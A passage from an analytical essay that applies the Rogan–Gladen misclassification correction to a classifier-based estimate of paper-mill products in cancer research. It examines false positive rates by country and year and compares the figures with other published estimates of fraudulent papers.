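The study's 95% confidence interval for the overall share is 9.83% to 9.90%. The team calculated it by drawing 1,000 random samples from the screened papers, each as large as the full collection and with repeats allowed, and measuring how much the flagged share varied between samples.

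This procedure treats every flag as correct, so a wrongly flagged paper counts as flagged in every sample that includes it. The interval is narrow because the collection is enormous, and it would be just as narrow if half the flags were wrong. It shows that random sampling error in the flagged share is tiny, as expected, since the team screened the whole collection.

### From the flagged share to the prevalence

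Epidemiologists face the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Rogan and Gladen proposed the usual correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). In the abstract, they call the frequency of positive tests "a bad estimate" of prevalence.

Their correction starts by splitting the flagged share into correct and mistaken flags:

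flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Subtracting the false positive rate, 1 − specificity, from both sides and collecting the terms that contain the prevalence gives:

flagged share + specificity − 1 = prevalence × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Dividing both sides by the last bracket gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

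The numerator removes the flags that the classifier would produce even if no mills existed. The denominator is how much the flagged share would rise if the prevalence went from zero to 100%.

Scancar and colleagues do not make this correction. The table below applies it to their published counts, first with the error rates from the internal validation and then with those from the external one.

| Calculated from the published counts | Internal rates | External rates |
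|---|---|---|
| Estimated prevalence | 6.7% | 10.4% |
| Mill products | 177,000 | 276,000 |
| Mill products missed | 24,000 | 35,000 |
| Genuine papers flagged | 108,000 | 21,000 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 41% | 8% |

The two estimates differ by about 100,000 mill products, mainly because one uses a false positive rate of 4.4% and the other 0.9%. The classifier screened more than two million genuine papers, so a difference of a few percentage points has a large effect.

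*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, gives a formula for the extra uncertainty that comes from estimating the error rates. With the internal rates, the formula gives a 95% interval of about 3.9% to 9.5% for the prevalence. Nearly all of that width comes from having only 275 controls, and the sampling error behind the published interval contributes less than a thousandth of the variance. With the external rates, the interval is 10.1% to 10.8%. Neither interval accounts for the more serious problem that the error rates may be wrong for the literature at large.

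The correction also shows that the team's example, in which 10% of papers come from mills and about 30% of flags are wrong, does not match the screening results. Under those assumptions, the classifier would have flagged about 12.6% of the papers, or 333,000, but it flagged 261,245. If 10% of the papers did come from mills and the classifier caught 87% of them, the false positive rate would have to be about 1.3%, and only 12% of the flags would be wrong. The 30% figure is a reasonable illustration of how predictive value works, but it does not describe the papers the team screened.

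Sabel, Knaack and colleagues (2025) made a similar correction in *Fake publications in biomedical science*. They scored papers on features such as a private email address, a hospital affiliation and a country with many paper-mill retractions. In a test on 400 known fakes and 400 presumed genuine papers, their rule caught 94% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 11.5% of the others. It then flagged 16.3% of 1,000 biomedical papers from 2023. Correcting for these errors lowered the estimated share of fakes to 5.8%, which means that only about a third of the flags were right.

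A raw flagged share can therefore be far too high. Zhang, Wang and colleagues nevertheless use the 9.87% as "a conservative lower bound on fraudulent activity" in *The Universal Law of Academic Capital* (2026). It would be a lower bound on paper-mill products only if the number the classifier missed was at least as large as the number of genuine papers it flagged. At the internal rates, it flagged more than four times as many genuine papers as it missed paper-mill products.

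The flagged share could also be about right because false positives and missed mill papers happen to cancel out. If the classifier catches 87% of mill papers, this happens when the false positive rate is about 1.5%, which lies between the two measured rates, but only if close to 10% of all papers come from mills. With the same error rates, the classifier would overestimate the share in a field with fewer mill papers and underestimate it in a field with more.

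If the classifier catches only half of all paper-mill papers instead of 87%, the estimated prevalence rises to 12% with the internal false positive rate and 18% with the external one, so the 10.4% is not an upper limit.

### What the groups with few flags rule out

In some groups of papers, the classifier flags so few that the flagged share sets a low upper limit on the false positive rate. The flagged share is a weighted average of the rate at which the classifier flags mill products and the rate at which it flags genuine papers, which is the false positive rate. As long as the classifier flags mill products more often than genuine papers, the false positive rate can't be higher than the flagged share.

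The false-positive rate was therefore no more than about 1% for cancer papers from the early 2000s and about 2% for American papers, both well below the 4.4% in the internal validation. Applying the internal validation's error rates to American papers gives an impossible prevalence of about −3%. Edwards and colleagues explain that such a result means the assumed error rates could not have produced the observed share of flagged papers, whatever the true prevalence. About a third of the controls in the internal validation were Taiwanese or Chinese papers, and its error rates don't apply to American research.

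The same reasoning applies to the roughly 2.15 million papers that the team did not attribute to China. The classifier flagged 83,338 of them, or 3.9%, so the average false positive rate for those papers must be below 3.9%, and lower still if some of the flags were right.

This is good news for most genuine authors, but the limits apply only to averages. American papers include many studies of epidemiology, patient care and health policy, which rarely resemble the training cases. If 5% of genuine American papers were studies of one gene in one cancer and the classifier wrongly flagged 20% of them, they would add only one percentage point to the American flagged share, so the 2% limit would still hold.

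For the same reason, the limits do not apply to recent molecular papers from China, which resemble the training cases in subject, period and probably phrasing.

### The estimate for China

Since nobody has measured the false positive rate for ordinary Chinese papers, the best available approach is to try several values. These calculations assume that the classifier catches 87% of mill products:

| Assumed false positive rate | Estimated prevalence in China | Mill products | Genuine papers flagged |
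|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | 201,000 | 3,000 |
| 5% | 37% | 187,000 | 16,000 |
| 12% | 32% | 158,000 | 41,000 |

The 12% false-positive rate comes from the earlier, uncertain inference about controls from Taiwan and China. Raising the rate from 1% to 12% multiplies the number of wrongly flagged papers by nearly 14, which matters a great deal to their authors, but it lowers the estimated prevalence only from 40% to 32%. At 20%, the upper end of the range for those controls, the estimate is still 23%.

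The estimate would fall to 10% only if the classifier wrongly flagged about 30% of genuine Chinese papers, which seems unlikely, although nobody has tested it. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that mills have produced a substantial share of Chinese cancer research, provided the error rate for genuine papers is not far higher than the available evidence suggests, but the evidence does not support a figure as precise as 36%.

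The estimate for the United States varies much more, in relative terms, with the assumed false positive rate. With 2% of papers flagged, the estimated prevalence is 1.7% if the false positive rate is 0.5%, 1.2% if it is 1%, and zero if it is 2%. The flags therefore cannot show whether mills have sold thousands of cancer papers to American researchers or almost none.

### How much of the rise is real

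There are several reasons to think the classifier's error rates changed between 1999 and 2024. If they had stayed the same, the rise in the flagged share from 1% to more than 15% could only mean that mill products had become much more common.

The paper-mill examples used to train the classifier date mostly from 2013 to 2023. Scancar and colleagues say the low flagged share before 2010 may reflect this rather than a near absence of mill papers. The Conversation's *Fake papers are contaminating the world's scientific literature, fueling a corrupt industry* (2025) reports that the earliest paper retracted over suspected mill involvement appeared in 2004. If the classifier caught only 20% of mill papers from before 2010 and wrongly flagged 0.5% of genuine ones, a flagged share of 1% would mean that about 2.6% of papers came from mills.

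Genuine research may also have come to look more like the training cases, since the classifier could treat some vocabulary that became popular in the 2010s as a sign of a mill. Sabel and colleagues found a similar change with one of their simpler rules, which flagged any paper with both a private email address and a hospital affiliation. Its false positive rate rose from 1% for control papers from 2000 to 8% for those from 2010. The rule used authors' details rather than the text, and some of the 2010 controls may have been undetected fakes, but the example shows that it is unsafe to assume a false positive rate stays constant.

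The growing share of Chinese papers could explain only part of the rise in the flagged share. Even if the classifier wrongly flagged 12% of Chinese papers and 1% of others, an increase in China's share from 5% to 35% would, with no mills, raise the flagged share from 1.6% to 4.9%, less than a quarter of the observed increase. Explaining the rest without mills would require a false positive rate of about 15% across the whole literature, which is very hard to believe when only 2% of American papers are flagged. The number of mill papers has therefore almost certainly grown, though how fast is uncertain.

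Scancar and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to the yearly number of flagged papers up to 2022, and it accounted for 92% of the variation (R² = 0.92). The fit provides little evidence about mills specifically, because the yearly number also grows when scientists publish more cancer papers of every kind, and any gradual change in the classifier's error rates would also affect the curve.

The team offers three explanations for the flattening after 2022. Publishers may have begun to keep mill papers out, mills may have changed their templates after ChatGPT arrived, or PubMed may not yet have listed all the papers from the latest years. Late listing should reduce the total number of papers as well as the number flagged, so it would lower the flagged share only if the missing papers were more likely than others to be flagged.

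New templates are the most worrying possibility because they could hide an increase. For example, if the prevalence rose from 16% to 20% while the classifier's sensitivity fell from 87% to 60%, the flagged share would drop from 14.8% to 12.8%, assuming a false positive rate of 1%. The problem would appear to be easing.

Formulaic research can change quickly. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Spick, 2025) describes a search for papers that link one factor to one health condition using NHANES, an American health survey. The search found an average of four a year from 2014 to 2021, but 190 in 2024 by early October. These papers are not specific to cancer, but a classifier trained largely on gene studies would probably miss mill papers written in that form.

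A sharp fall in sensitivity on mill papers from 2023 and 2024 would suggest that mills are using new templates. Checking the yearly flagged share for the United States needs no new labels. If that share has stayed flat, it would suggest that changes in scientific vocabulary alone do not produce many flags.

### The earlier estimate of 3%

Scancar and colleagues compare their result with Day's earlier estimate of about 3% for biology and medicine. According to The Conversation, that estimate refers to work published in 2022, and Day put the figure for all of science at up to 2%.

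Day estimated that 3% of papers came from mills, while the 9.87% is the share of papers that resemble mill products, before any correction for errors. The 9.87% is also an average over 26 years. In the year Day's estimate covers, the flagged share of cancer papers was over 16%, so the gap for that year is wider than the gap between 3% and 9.87%.

The estimates could still both be right. The cancer papers made up about 15% of the 17.4 million journal articles from which the team selected them. If 10% of cancer papers came from mills, they would add 1.5 percentage points to the figure for biomedicine, and the total would be 3% if about 1.8% of all other papers also came from mills. If the share in cancer were 15%, which is closer to what the correction gives for the early 2020s, the share in the rest of biomedicine would have to be only about 0.9% for the total to stay at 3%.

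Sabel and colleagues' corrected figure of 5.8% for 2023 suggests that the rest of biomedicine isn't that clean. But their estimate is also sensitive to the assumed false positive rate, and they applied rates from papers published in 2000 and 2010 to papers from 2023. If their rule had wrongly flagged 14% of genuine papers in 2023 instead of 11.5%, the estimate would have been 2.9%. The available figures for biomedicine are too uncertain to confirm or contradict the result for cancer.

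### Correcting the total group by group

The classifier's errors can be corrected in a total over millions of papers, although they do not cancel out. Edwards and colleagues recommend using separate error rates for groups in which a test performs differently. For the cancer papers, that means estimating the number of paper-mill products in each group and adding the estimates.

A simple version divides the papers into those from China and all others, again with a sensitivity of 87% for both:

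| False positive rate in China | False positive rate elsewhere | Total mill products | Overall prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 273,000 | 10.3% |
| 12% | 1% | 229,000 | 8.7% |
| 12% | 2% | 205,000 | 7.7% |
| 18% | 2% | 175,000 | 6.6% |

The estimate in the last row is close to the 6.7% that came from applying the internal rates to all papers. If the false positive rate outside China is 2%, the overall figure can be that low only if the classifier wrongly flags nearly one in five genuine Chinese papers. An estimate between 7% and 10% fits the shares for individual countries better, unless the classifier misses far more paper-mill papers than the tests suggest.

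Two groups are too few for a proper correction. Error rates probably vary by topic and year within each country, so a better correction would treat recent Chinese gene studies, for example, separately from older Chinese surveys. Each group would need its own verified papers, both genuine and fake.

The investigators should spend some of their effort on papers from outside China. Raising the false positive rate in China by one percentage point lowers the estimated total by about 4,000 mill products, while the same change elsewhere lowers it by about 24,000, because the classifier screened more than four times as many papers from other countries. Verifying a large random sample of ordinary papers from outside China would therefore narrow the estimate considerably, even though few of those papers are flagged.
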